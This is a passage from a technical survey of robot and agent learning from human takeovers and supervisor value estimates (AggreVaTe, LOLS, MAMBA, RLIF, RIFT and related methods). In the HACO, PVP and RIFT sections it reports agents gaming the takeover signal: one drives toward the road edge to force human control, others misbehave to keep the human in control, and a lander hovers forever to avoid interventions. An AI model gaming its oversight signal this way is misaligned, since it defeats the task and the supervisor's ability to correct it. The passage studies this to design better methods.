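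These experiments used labels on fixed sets of examples, and Burns and colleagues' supervisor labelled them without regard to what the student would have answered. A human supervisor, however, takes over when they object to what the agent is doing. If the agent has learned a better way to do the task from earlier training and the supervisor doesn't recognise it as better, the supervisor will take over mostly when the agent uses it, and copying those takeovers will train it out of the agent. A short session with few takeovers might do little damage, but repeated retraining on all the corrections brings the agent closer to the perfect imitation that Burns and colleagues warn about.

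### The same movements, faster

A robot can work faster than the people whose slow demonstrations it copied. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to speed up copied skills without further learning by trial and error.

Simply sending the same commands at shorter intervals often fails because a fast-moving arm lags behind its commands, and the robot ends up in situations that the demonstrations don't cover. SAIL therefore trains the robot to predict the positions that the arm actually reached in the demonstrations, rather than the positions the operator commanded, and uses a more precise controller to follow them. It slows down for intricate movements and when the gripper is about to open or close. It also keeps each new plan consistent with the last one, unless the arm has strayed too far for the old plan to be a useful guide.

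Computing time limits how fast the robot can act. The robot follows its previous plan while it computes the next, so each plan's actions must last until the next plan is ready. If planning takes 0.2 seconds and each plan supplies ten usable actions, each action must last at least 0.02 seconds.

Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues tested SAIL on seven tasks with real robots, making ten attempts at each, and compared it with a simpler system that just ran the copied policy faster. Speeds in the table are relative to the human demonstrations.

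| Task | SAIL: speed | SAIL: success | Simple speed-up: speed | Simple speed-up: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a board | 3.3× | 70% | 2.3× | 90% |
| Plating fruit | 2.7× | 80% | 1.7× | 60% |
| Baking | 2.5× | 100% | 2.3× | 90% |
| Serving with two arms | 2.4× | 70% | 1.4× | 40% |
| Packing chicken | 2.3× | 90% | 1.3× | 40% |
| Folding cloth | 2.2× | 30% | 2.1× | 10% |
| Stacking cups | 1.8× | 40% | 1.9× | 10% |

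The headline speed-up of 3.2 times comes from wiping the board, the one task where SAIL succeeded less often than the simpler system. The researchers suspect that its controller did not adapt well to sustained contact at high speed. These tests didn't include the copied policy at its original pace, so they don't show how much the extra speed reduced reliability. The researchers did make that comparison in simulation, and the drop was small. The robot moved a can 3.2 times as fast as in the demonstrations, and its success rate fell from 97 to 92 per cent. On a task that needed precision almost throughout, the speed-up was only about 1.2 times.

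SAIL improves a return that discounts later rewards, but it can't raise the undiscounted return in the two-junction problem, because the agent would only reach the reward of 5 sooner. SAIL's designers chose to favor speed and set the rules for when to slow down, whereas the Ethernet robot became faster through a reward.

Takeovers are unlikely to add much to this kind of gain. They tend to record delicate recoveries, where SAIL would slow down. Most of the time savings come from easy stretches, where the supervisor doesn't take over. Speed also makes supervision harder. If a person needs one second to react, a robot running at three times the demonstrated speed will complete three seconds' worth of the demonstrated movement before the takeover begins.

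### Joining the good parts of different episodes

The best way to do a task may not appear in any single recording, even if every part of it appears somewhere. Researchers call combining such parts "stitching". Suppose two recordings pass through the same halfway point. One takes 10 seconds to get there and another 20 to finish, and the other takes 20 and then 10. Combining the two faster halves takes 20 seconds, compared with 30 for either recording.

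Plain behaviour cloning can produce this combination, but only by luck, because the agent can't learn from the copied actions which halves to prefer. If it is equally likely to copy either recording in each half of the task, a quarter of its attempts will take 20 seconds, a quarter will take 40, and the average will still be 30.

An agent that copies can fail to connect separate recordings if it receives a goal as part of its input. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) describes two sets of recordings that cross in the middle, one starting at location A and the other ending at location B. An agent that must go from A to B has never seen that start paired with that goal. Cloned agents often fail such tests, although changing how the agent represents situations during training helps. Language models have a similar weakness. Abreu and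 colleagues asked their model questions that required one fact from each of two experts, and it answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. It answered more than 60 per cent correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step.

Another approach is to improve the recordings before the agent copies them. *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022) looks for places where a different action would have led from one recording into another, and rewrites the recording to include the switch. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) does something similar for robots, including a two-armed one that folds laundry. It generates short connecting movements, uses a learned model to check that the robot can make them, and adds them to the data. These connections let the robot skip detours and use the good parts of failed episodes. The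 method still has to identify which segments are worth connecting.

Takeovers have an advantage here because they connect situations that demonstrations often leave unconnected. When a supervisor rescues an agent and returns control, the recording shows a way from a bad situation back to a familiar one. If the method also keeps the agent's own actions from before and after the takeover, those may be worth combining with the supervisor's.

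Even when the recordings include every step of the best route, the agent may still not know to choose it. Suppose the two-junction problem has two supervisors. One turns left at A and takes the long road at B, earning 4. The other turns right at A, earning 5, but would take the short road if placed at B. Full demonstrations from these two would never show the short road, but a takeover can if the agent turns left and the second supervisor takes control at B. The recordings then contain both halves of the best route, but the agent has only seen a supervisor's left turn at A end with 4 and a right turn end with 5. To prefer the left turn, it would have to learn that B can now lead to 10 and use that value when choosing at A.

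## What if the agent learns how good each action is?

An agent that copies its supervisor learns which action the supervisor chose, but not how good the other actions were. In the example with two supervisors, the agent could learn the value of turning left at A by turning left, letting the second supervisor finish the episode, and recording the return of 10. Ross and Bagnell (2014) built a training method on this idea, AggreVaTe ("Aggregate Values to Imitate"), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*.

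### A takeover used as a measurement

Each AggreVaTe episode produces one measurement:

1. The agent acts until a randomly chosen step t.
2. It tries some action a in the situation s it has reached.
3. The supervisor takes over and finishes the episode.
4. The system records s, t and a, along with the total cost from step t onwards.

In the first round, the supervisor also acts before step t, because the agent has not learned anything yet. After each round, the agent retrains on all the records so far. A simple way is to fit a function that predicts the cost of each action in each situation, and always choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. In terms of returns, the agent estimates the supervisor's action values, Q(s, a), and picks the action with the highest value.

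Unlike an ordinary takeover, this one starts at a random moment and lasts until the end of the episode. If the supervisor handed control back, the result would depend on both policies and would no longer measure the supervisor's values.

Measuring how good each action is helps even when the agent only has to match its supervisor. Ross and Bagnell give the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. DAgger treats every disagreement with the supervisor as equally bad. Once the car goes straight over the edge, the supervisor's label is always "straight ahead", which is very easy to copy, so an agent that drives off the cliff early could have a low error rate. An AggreVaTe agent would learn that going over the edge ends badly no matter who drives afterwards.

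### Why the highest-valued action can beat the supervisor

Suppose the agent knows the supervisor's action values exactly and always picks the action with the highest value, which researchers call policy improvement. The supervisor's choice has an advantage of zero on average, so the best action has an advantage of at least zero in every situation. By the performance difference lemma, the agent therefore does at least as well as the supervisor, and it does better if it ever reaches a situation where another action is better than the supervisor's choice.

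AggreVaTe's published guarantee does not show this gain:

J(agent) ≤ J(supervisor) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that shrinks as training continues

J is again the expected total cost. ε_class measures how far the best policy available to the agent falls short of always choosing the highest-valued action, and ε_regret measures how far the agent's successive policies fall short of that best policy. Like DAgger's bound, this bound only limits how much worse the agent can be than the supervisor. Any improvement over the supervisor drops out of the bound in the last step of the proof, where Ross and Bagnell replace the cost of the supervisor's action with the cost of the highest-valued action.

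*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* keeps the gain in view. With one supervisor whose values are known, its equation is

average return of the agent's policies = supervisor's return + Δ − ε − regret per round

Δ is the total advantage of the highest-valued actions, averaged over the situations the agent reached, and is never negative. ε is the loss from a limited choice of policies. The agent beats its supervisor when Δ is larger than the other two terms combined.

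### Where one round of improvement stops

In the original two-junction problem, with its single supervisor, Δ is zero at A:

| Who finishes the episode | Left at A | Right at A | Short road at B | Long road at B | Best choices | Return from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor | 4 | 5 | 10 | 4 | Right, short | 5 |
| The agent after one round | 10 | 5 | 10 | 4 | Left, short | 10 |

One round corrects the agent's choice at B, if the agent gets there early in training. The return from A stays at 5, because the left turn's value is still based on taking the long road afterwards. In a second round, the improved agent finishes the episodes, which raises the left turn's value to 10.

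One round would have been enough if the supervisor's mistake had been on their usual route. Suppose turning right at A were worth only 3. The supervisor would then turn left and take the long road for a return of 4. An agent that used the supervisor's values would also turn left, but would take the short road and get 10.

The supervisor's values can also overestimate how well the agent will do. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. A skilled supervisor drives the narrow road quickly, so choosing it gets a better value. AggreVaTe may then train the agent to take the narrow road even if the agent can't learn to drive well enough to stay on it, and the agent would eventually go over a cliff.

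They suggest a variant that reverses the roles. The supervisor acts up to the random step, then the agent tries an action and finishes the episode, so the measured values reflect the agent's own skill. This variant is guaranteed to match any available policy that visits roughly the same situations as the supervisor. The guarantee doesn't cover the best policy in the two-junction problem, because the supervisor never goes to B and the agent would get no practice there.

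### Letting either of them finish

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) introduces LOLS ("Locally Optimal Learning to Search"), a method for problems such as parsing a sentence, where a program builds its answer through a series of choices. The agent acts up to a given step, and the system tries every available action there. After each one, the supervisor finishes the episode with probability β and the agent with probability 1 − β.

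Suppose an agent in the two-junction problem has learned to take the short road at B. Under LOLS, the left turn would have an average value of 4β + 10(1 − β), which is more than 5 whenever β is below 5/6. At β = 0.5, the value Chang and colleagues used in their experiments, the left turn is worth 7, so the agent takes it and gets 10.

The guarantee for LOLS has two parts:

β × [J(agent) − J(supervisor)] + (1 − β) × G ≤ Tδ

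G is the sum, over the T steps, of how much the agent could save by changing its choice at that step alone, so it is never negative. δ is the average learning error, which may not vanish even with unlimited data. A small δ leaves two possibilities. The agent may already be much better than the supervisor, which makes the first part very negative and leaves room for G to be large. Otherwise, the agent does at least about as well as the supervisor and is close to a local optimum, meaning that changing any single decision wouldn't help much.

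A local optimum can still be a poor result. The supervisor's own policy in the two-junction problem is a local optimum, since correcting only one of its two choices doesn't raise the return. An agent that began with those two choices could stay at a return of 5 without violating the guarantee.

The parsing experiments tested LOLS with one optimal supervisor and two poor ones, all of them programs. One poor supervisor made the right choice when it was obvious and an arbitrary one otherwise, and the other always made arbitrary choices. The table gives the percentage of words that the trained agent attached to the correct place in the sentence's structure.

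| Supervisor | Supervisor always finishes | Either finishes (LOLS) | Agent always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Partly arbitrary | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With LOLS, replacing the optimal supervisor with an arbitrary one lowered the agent's score by only about one percentage point. When the supervisor always finished the task after the tested step, the drop was 15 points. Chang and colleagues don't list the supervisors' own scores, so it's unclear how far ahead the agent was, but a program that makes arbitrary choices would parse very badly. It also mattered who acted before the tested step. When the arbitrary supervisor did, scores were between 65 and 69 per cent, regardless of who finished. On another task, detecting network intrusions, it made no difference who finished, as long as the agent acted first.

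The agent could surpass an arbitrary supervisor because it also learned from the correct parse of every training sentence. The supervisor supplied some of the endings, but the costs came from labelled data.

Reaching even a local optimum can take a long time. Suppose an episode has T decisions with two options each, so that a policy is a string of T zeros and ones. An algorithm learns the exact loss of every policy that differs from its current one in a single decision, moves to the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. Chang and colleagues show that the losses can be arranged so that the number of moves grows in proportion to 2^T. With three decisions, the algorithm can go through 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110, taking four moves to reach a policy that differs from the first in only two places.

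This is a worst case for an arbitrary starting policy, and the construction fails if the agent is scored only by its number of wrong decisions. It still shows that an agent with a very poor supervisor may need an exponentially long search, even with perfect information about each individual change.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Another way past the limit at A is to consider several of the agent's own actions before relying on the supervisor's values. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, call their version THOR. Leaving out discounting, the agent chooses its next k actions to maximize

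r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k + V(s_k+1)

Here r₁ to r_k are the rewards for those actions, and V is the return to expect if the supervisor acts from the situation they lead to. With k = 1, this is the choice AggreVaTe makes. If k covers the whole episode, the supervisor's values are no longer used and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two-junction problem, k = 2 is enough, because the agent then compares 10 for left then short with 5 for right. A route that was better only after three consecutive departures from the supervisor's choices would need k = 3.

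The theory behind THOR shows how much looking ahead can help. Suppose the estimates of V differ from the best achievable values by ε, and later rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step. An agent that looks one step ahead can fall short of the best policy by on the order of εγ/(1 − γ). With k steps, the shortfall is at most on the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.99, the multiplier on ε is 99 for one step, about 9.5 for ten and about 1.5 for fifty. However, a longer horizon is harder to learn from, because more of each result depends on chance and on later actions.

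Sun, Bagnell and Boots did not use takeovers in their experiments. They trained a program as the supervisor, recorded it doing each task, and estimated V from the recordings and their rewards. This would save a human supervisor a lot of work, but the estimates can be poor in situations the demonstrations don't cover. On four simulated tasks with continuous movements, an agent that looked one step ahead learned very little. To perform well, it needed k to be about 20 to 30 per cent of the episode, so it had to work out long stretches for itself.

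### Several supervisors, including the agent

*Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* extends AggreVaTe to several supervisors with a method called MAMBA. It values each situation by the supervisor who would do best from there:

V_max(s) = the highest of V₁(s), V₂(s), …, V_K(s)

The agent picks the action with the highest sum of the reward and V_max for the next situation. If the values are exact, the agent does at least as well as the best supervisor from every situation. In one of the paper's examples, one supervisor always goes left and another always goes right, and each gets a return of 1/2. Switching between them once gives 3/4, and switching twice gives 1.

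MAMBA doesn't always find the best combination, because V_max assumes that a single supervisor will finish the episode. The paper gives a second example, which has the same problem as the two-junction one but with more supervisors. A route that needs several switches looks worse than one worth 3/4, so the agent misses the better route.

To estimate the values, the agent acts until a random step, and then a randomly chosen supervisor finishes the episode. MAMBA needs the resulting rewards but not the supervisor's actions. Its setting λ works much like THOR's k. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead, and at λ = 1 it does ordinary reinforcement learning.

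The tests used partly trained programs as supervisors on four simulated control tasks. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the best supervisor scored 87 and the worst 9. An agent that learned from the best one with λ = 0 clearly outperformed it but did not reach the optimum. Setting λ to 0.9 produced a higher return, while 0.5 did worse than both 0 and 0.9. In the MAMBA experiments, adding supervisors could also help even when each new one was worse than those already in use. The benefit was smaller on more complex robots, because the agent had to estimate more supervisors' values from the same number of episodes.

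*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) adds the agent itself to the list of supervisors. This solves the two-junction problem once the agent has learned the short road, because the agent's own value at B is then 10, so the left turn is also worth 10. The method, RPI, also estimates how uncertain each value is. When deciding who should finish an episode, it uses an optimistic estimate for the supervisors and a cautious one for the agent, so the agent relies on itself only once it is fairly sure that it is better.

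On eight simulated tasks, RPI scored higher than the best supervisor and five other training methods. As training went on, it learned less from the supervisors and more from its own results. On the pole-balancing task, it reached a return of 645 with three supervisors but stayed below 600 with any one of them alone. Liu and colleagues show that an agent can keep improving after it passes its supervisors, provided it continues to receive rewards.

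### Could a person do the supervisor's job?

All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, which can finish as many episodes as the researchers want. MAMBA used 256 episodes per training iteration on its two simulated legged robots. If a person had to finish half of them and each took 30 seconds, one iteration would take over an hour.

Copying makes much better use of a person's time. Ross and Bagnell note that DAgger can get a label at every step of an episode, while AggreVaTe may need a whole episode for one measurement. If episodes last 200 steps and the supervisor takes over halfway through on average, each measurement uses about 100 human actions. The 2,000 human actions that Kelly and colleagues collected in a typical round would provide only about 20 measurements. Ross and Bagnell suggest copying first to get a reasonable policy, then using AggreVaTe only to refine it.

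The measurements are also noisy. If one action leads to success 70 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, a conventional statistical test would need about 290 tries of each to detect the difference reliably. A network that learns from many similar situations at once needs fewer tries in each, but finding small improvements would still take many tries overall. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this problem in its analysis of AggreVaTe by assuming that the supervisor can supply the value of any action in the situations the agent meets. In each round, the algorithm runs one episode and the supervisor supplies one value for each available action. A robot arm that moves continuously has infinitely many possible actions, so the supervisor couldn't supply a value for each one.

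A person would also have to take control at random moments, sometimes just after the agent had tried something reckless. Human corrections in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study scored below full demonstrations, so the measured values might reflect how well a person does while recovering from the agent's mistakes, which could make good actions look worse than they are. Ordinary takeovers provide some measurements without extra work when the supervisor stays in control to the end, but they provide little information about situations in which the agent was doing well.

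The agent also has to get the costs from somewhere. Simulators provided them for THOR, MAMBA and RPI, but a real robot would need another source of task reward. Viano and colleagues, whose OVI method works without task reward, note that it is unclear how an agent could estimate the supervisor's values directly without it.

Ross and Bagnell also allow the supervisor to estimate the cost instead of finishing the episode. They argue that even a crude estimate, such as a very high cost for driving off a cliff, may improve the agent. This would save time, and the agent would depend on how well the supervisor judges actions instead of how well they perform them. A supervisor who always took the long road, but could see that the short one was worth 10, could give the agent the value it needs to turn left at A. A supervisor who thought the short road was worth 3 would steer it away from the best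 route.

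## What can be learned from when the supervisor takes over?

Every takeover signals that the supervisor disapproves of what the agent is doing, without the supervisor having to estimate costs. Several methods train the agent on that signal. They rely on the idea that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, as Luo, Dong and colleagues argue in *RLIF* (2023). Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while an agent that learns to avoid takeovers could learn to stay out of near-collisions. The second agent might then drive better than its supervisor, because its training depends on when the supervisor takes over and not on how well they drive afterwards.

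### From copying the rescue to avoiding it

An early method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL; Spencer et al.), turns each step of an episode into a constraint on the agent's action values. Actions that don't lead to a takeover must score as good enough, and those just before a takeover must score as bad. EIL treats the supervisor's actions during the takeover as a near-optimal way back to a good situation. An agent trained this way learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human driving.

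Settling for "good enough" was deliberate, because learning the best action in every situation would mean asking the supervisor in every situation. This is a problem for an agent that is meant to surpass its supervisor, because once it does nothing the supervisor objects to, the takeovers stop and it can learn nothing more from them.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put an explicit cost on takeovers. In their method, HACO, the agent learns one set of values that ranks the supervisor's action above the one it replaced, and another that predicts the cost of future takeovers. It tries to make the first high and the second low. Each takeover is charged once, at its first step:

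cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the supervisor's)

An action here combines steering with acceleration or braking. The cost is 0 if the two actions point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues tested why these details matter by removing them in experiments where people supervised a simulated car. With no penalty for takeovers, the agent learned that human control was valuable and drove straight for the edge of the road, which forced the human to take over. With a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover, the agent never left the starting point. The researchers suspect that people took over slightly too late, so the penalty sometimes fell on an action that was already correcting the mistake. Neither agent completed a test route, although the researchers ran each experiment only once.

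The full method completed 83 per cent of test routes, compared with 98 per cent for a human driver. It also drove cautiously, because the supervisors usually slowed the car when they took over.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) directly assigns a value of +1 to the supervisor's action and −1 to the action the agent would have taken at that moment. The method, PVP, then uses reinforcement learning without any reward to spread these values to earlier situations. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an action that leads to a value of +1 ten steps later gets about 0.90.

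Using +1 and −1 as rewards would be simpler, but it fails. The agent's rejected action never takes effect, so there is no observed outcome to pair with the −1. That leaves only the +1 for steps under human control. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to misbehave so that the human would keep control.

PVP completed 86 per cent of test routes in the same driving simulator, compared with 97 per cent for human demonstrations. Its average return was slightly higher than the human's, at 354 against 348, but it crashed more than twice as often. The simulator rewards progress and speed, so a driver can score well without being safe. These comparisons are also uncertain, because experiments that need a human supervisor are hard to repeat many times. The steering device may matter too. HACO completed only 14 per cent of routes in the PVP tests, where people steered with a keyboard.

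PVP gives the top value to whatever the supervisor does, including a poor correction. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people always demonstrate the desired action. A later version, in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025), moves even closer to copying by adding a term that trains the agent to reproduce the supervisor's actions. Within 15 minutes, it taught a four-legged robot and a delivery robot to follow a person or avoid collisions. The timing of takeovers made learning faster in all these methods, but none of them trains the agent to do better than the corrections it receives.

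### Takeovers as the only reward

RLIF ("reinforcement learning from intervention feedback") drops the assumption that corrections are good. It gives the step just before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, then runs standard reinforcement learning on all the data. The agent still learns from the supervisor's actions, because the data show what happens after them, but it isn't trained to copy them.

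If a supervisor takes over at step 40, the agent receives a reward of −1 for step 39. If an action at step 20 made the takeover inevitable, that action's value is about −0.83 with a discount of 0.99, so the agent can learn to avoid the original mistake as well as its last consequence.

For their simulations, Luo and colleagues needed a takeover rule. In situation s,

P(takeover) = β if Q_judge(s, supervisor's action) > Q_judge(s, agent's action) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

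Q_judge gives the action values of a separate reference policy, which serves as the judge. δ is a tolerance for slightly worse actions. With β at 0.95, the supervisor misses 5 per cent of the takeovers they should make and makes 5 per cent of those they shouldn't. In practice, the researchers used a relative tolerance, so the supervisor took over when the value of the agent's action was less than about 97 per cent of the value of their own. The rule separates skill at acting from skill at judging, since the supervisor's actions come from one policy and their judgement from another.

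The table shows results on three simulated tasks: hopping on one leg, walking on two, and turning a pen in a robotic hand. A score of 100 matches a reference expert, except on the pen task, where scores are success rates.

| Task | Supervisor's level | RLIF, informed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
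| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With informed takeovers, the agent far outperformed every weak supervisor. On Hopper, a supervisor that scored 15 produced an agent that scored 108, while an agent trained to copy the same supervisor's corrections scored 25.

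### How much of the gain came from the takeovers?

Random takeovers carry no judgement at all, yet they also produced scores of 75 to 104 on Hopper. Something else must have helped.

One likely source is the data the agents started with. Whatever the supervisor's level, each agent began with 50 expert demonstrations on Hopper or 10 on Walker. Behaviour cloning scored 65 on Hopper and 44 on Walker, well above the weakest supervisors. An agent whose supervisor scored 15 could therefore also learn from much better demonstrations. Random penalties may even have steered it towards the demonstrated behaviour, because the demonstrations always carried a reward of 0 while the agent's own steps sometimes carried −1. HG-DAgger began with the same demonstrations, so its score of 25 suggests that the weak supervisor's corrections undid some of what it had learned from the demonstrations.

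Judgement still mattered a great deal on Walker, where the supervisor at 20 produced an agent at 19 with random takeovers and at 103 with informed ones. But this supervisor's judgement came from a policy at about 110. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with worse judges:

| Supervisor's level on Walker | Judge at about 10 | Judge at about 60 | Judge at about 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
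| about 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

With the weak supervisor, the agent's score fell by two thirds, to 34, as the judge got worse. The agent still did better than both the supervisor and the judge, but worse than an agent that had only cloned the demonstrations. The simulations suggest that an agent can far surpass a supervisor who acts badly but judges very well.

It isn't clear how many people fit that description. RLIF's takeover rule depends on the value of the agent's latest action, but the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study responded to several steps of poor progress.

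Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials. These results show that human takeovers can provide a usable reward. But the paper gives no success rate for the operator, so there is no evidence that the robot became better than the person who trained it. Twenty trials also leave some doubt about the robot's reliability, because an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would get a perfect score about one time in eight.

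### What RLIF's guarantee covers

The theory seems to promise that good judgement is enough. If a policy's shortfall is the best possible return minus its own, then

shortfall(agent) ≤ min{shortfall(judge), shortfall(supervisor)} + δε/(1 − γ)

γ is the discount per step, and ε is the rate at which the agent's choice differs from the judge's or from the supervisor's, whichever rate is higher. The corresponding bound for DAgger uses the supervisor's shortfall instead of the minimum. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but both bounds are only upper limits on the shortfall, and a tighter limit doesn't show that a method performs better.

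The proof, in the paper's appendix, also relies on a different takeover rule from the one in the experiments. In the proof, the supervisor takes over if the agent's action is more than δ worse than the judge's action, according to the judge's values, or more than δ worse than the supervisor's action, according to the supervisor's values. The experimental rule never compares the agent's action with the judge's.

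A further assumption is that the supervisor's own policy would avoid takeovers as well as any policy can. This excludes the most interesting case, a supervisor who judges much better than they act, because many of their own actions would deserve a takeover by their own standards. The assumption can hold for such a supervisor only if the tolerance δ is large, which makes the last term of the bound large too. If δ is small, the supervisor must act nearly as well as they judge, so the terms inside the minimum are nearly equal.

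If the supervisor doesn't take over, the agent's action is at most δ worse than theirs, and it could be better by any amount. Since each disagreement reduces value by at most δ, the performance difference lemma directly shows that the agent's return is at most δε/(1 − γ) below both the supervisor's and the judge's. This is a lower bound, like the guarantees for DAgger and AggreVaTe, so the agent could still surpass both the supervisor and the judge. One step in the proof also includes an upper bound, that the agent's return exceeds theirs by at most δε/(1 − γ). That would mean RLIF could never produce an agent much better than its supervisor, but the upper bound doesn't follow from the takeover rule.

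### Takeover rules at the two junctions

The two-junction problem shows how much depends on what the supervisor compares the agent with. Suppose the agent is penalized for the choice that provoked the takeover, and the supervisor makes no random errors.

| Values used to judge | Agent compared with | Takeover at A | Takeover at B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's | The supervisor's own action | If it turns left | Never | Turns right, for 5 |
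| The best policy's | The supervisor's own action | Never | Never | No reason to prefer any route |
| The best policy's | The best action | If it turns right | If it takes the long road | Left, then short, for 10 |

This supervisor values the left turn at 4 and the right turn at 5, so the first row requires a tolerance below 1. The agent learns the supervisor's route.

The second row is RLIF's experimental rule with a perfect judge, and it produces no takeovers. An agent that turns right is doing exactly what the supervisor would do, so comparing the two actions can't trigger a takeover. Turning left is better than the supervisor's action, so it doesn't trigger one either, and the same reasoning applies at B. In Luo and colleagues' tasks, the movements are continuous and the agent rarely does exactly what the supervisor would, so the rule has more differences to judge, but it still can't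 penalize a mistake that the agent and supervisor share.

Comparing the agent with the best action solves the problem. The right turn is worth 5 and the left turn 10, so the agent gets a penalty for turning right if the tolerance is below 5, and for taking the long road if it is below 6. However, this requires the supervisor to object when the agent does what they would have done. That could make sense for someone who knows that the short road is best but can't drive it. They couldn't do any better after taking over, but the agent would learn what it needed to know from the takeover itself.

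RLIF's bound doesn't guarantee this improvement. It assumes that a supervisor who turns right would not trigger takeovers, which requires a tolerance of at least 5. An agent that turns right would then avoid takeovers too. The judge's return is 10 and the permitted loss at A is 5, so the agent could stop improving at a return of 5, which the supervisor already gets.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

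If the tolerance is between 5 and 6, an agent can avoid every takeover either by turning right for 5 or by turning left and taking the short road for 10. The takeovers contain no information about which is better. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) analyse the general problem in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps discounted. If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor takes over when the agent does a in s, the expected takeover rate is

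I(d) = the sum of d(s, a) × φ(s, a) over all situations and actions

where d(s, a) is how often the policy does a in s. The descriptions of all possible policies form a many-sided shape with flat faces, and I is linear. The policies with the fewest takeovers therefore make up one face of the shape, which could be a single corner or something much larger.

The size of that face depends on when the supervisor takes over. If they take over at every departure from the best policy, the face contains only the best policy. If they take over only for one particular mistake, it contains every policy that avoids that mistake, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the takeovers are by the gap in true return between the best and worst policies on the face.

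An experiment with a simulated lunar lander demonstrated the problem. The supervisor, a program, intervened only when the craft was descending too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed. HACO's stationary car is a similar outcome with a human supervisor, although poor timing may have caused it.

No general rule can pick the right policy from such a face. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains at least two distinct policies in this description, then whichever one a rule selects, some task exists for which another is better. Their remedy is to bring in the agent's prior policy, meaning the one it had before training on takeovers, which often comes from copying demonstrations. Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT) maximizes

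E[the sum over t of γᵗ × (−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω × D_t)]

D_t measures how far the agent's action probabilities in situation s_t have moved from those of the prior policy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The weight ω is small, so the agent puts avoiding takeovers first and uses the prior policy mainly to choose among the options that remain. For the lander, a prior policy that tries to land, even clumsily, is enough to rule out hovering. The trained policy provably provokes no more takeovers than the prior policy did. It isn't guaranteed to earn a higher return, because takeovers may not reflect how well the agent does the task.

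In the standard lander test, RIFT agents landed successfully 99 per cent of the time and RLIF agents 62 per cent. When the supervisor missed 99 per cent of the occasions for a takeover, RIFT agents still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for RLIF agents. False alarms harmed RIFT more than missed takeovers did, because each one ended the attempt and hid what would have followed. When false alarms would have interrupted 99 per cent of otherwise good landings, RIFT's success rate dropped to 61 per cent, about the same as RLIF's.

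The prior policy has to contain information that the takeovers lack. Pronovost and colleagues checked this by training a prior policy only on the takeover signal. That policy landed nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved it.

None of this shows an agent surpassing its supervisor. The simulated supervisors were programs trained on the true reward to act as well as possible, so the agents could not beat them, and the study had no human subjects. One experiment does show that an agent can use different methods from its supervisor's. The researchers set the takeover rule so strictly that it would have interrupted the expert's own descents. RIFT agents then approached the ground more slowly than the expert or the prior policy ever had, and some circled back to try again when their first attempt failed.

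RIFT's preference for the prior policy can also hold an agent back, especially when takeovers give little information about which behavior is better. Suppose the agent in the two-junction problem first copied the supervisor, so that it almost always turns right at A. With a tolerance between 5 and 6, both routes avoid takeovers, so RIFT would choose the familiar one and keep getting 5. With a tolerance below 5, turning right leads to takeovers, and the agent can learn to get 10 as long as the prior policy sometimes turns left.

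### When takeovers come late

The later a takeover comes, the harder it is to tell which action caused it. RLIF penalizes the last step before the takeover, and the learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions were at fault. In Pronovost and colleagues' lander experiments, RLIF's success rate fell to 1 per cent when each intervention came 32 steps late, while RIFT's stayed at 99 per cent even with a delay of 64 steps. Because late takeovers are less informative, learning depends more on the prior policy.

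Those delays were fixed, but Zhu and colleagues found that people's delays varied from one takeover to the next, and that this undermined EIL. When the supervisor reacts late, EIL treats some of the behaviour that led to the trouble as acceptable. Labelling a longer stretch as bad didn't work either, because the stretch included safe actions as well as dangerous ones.

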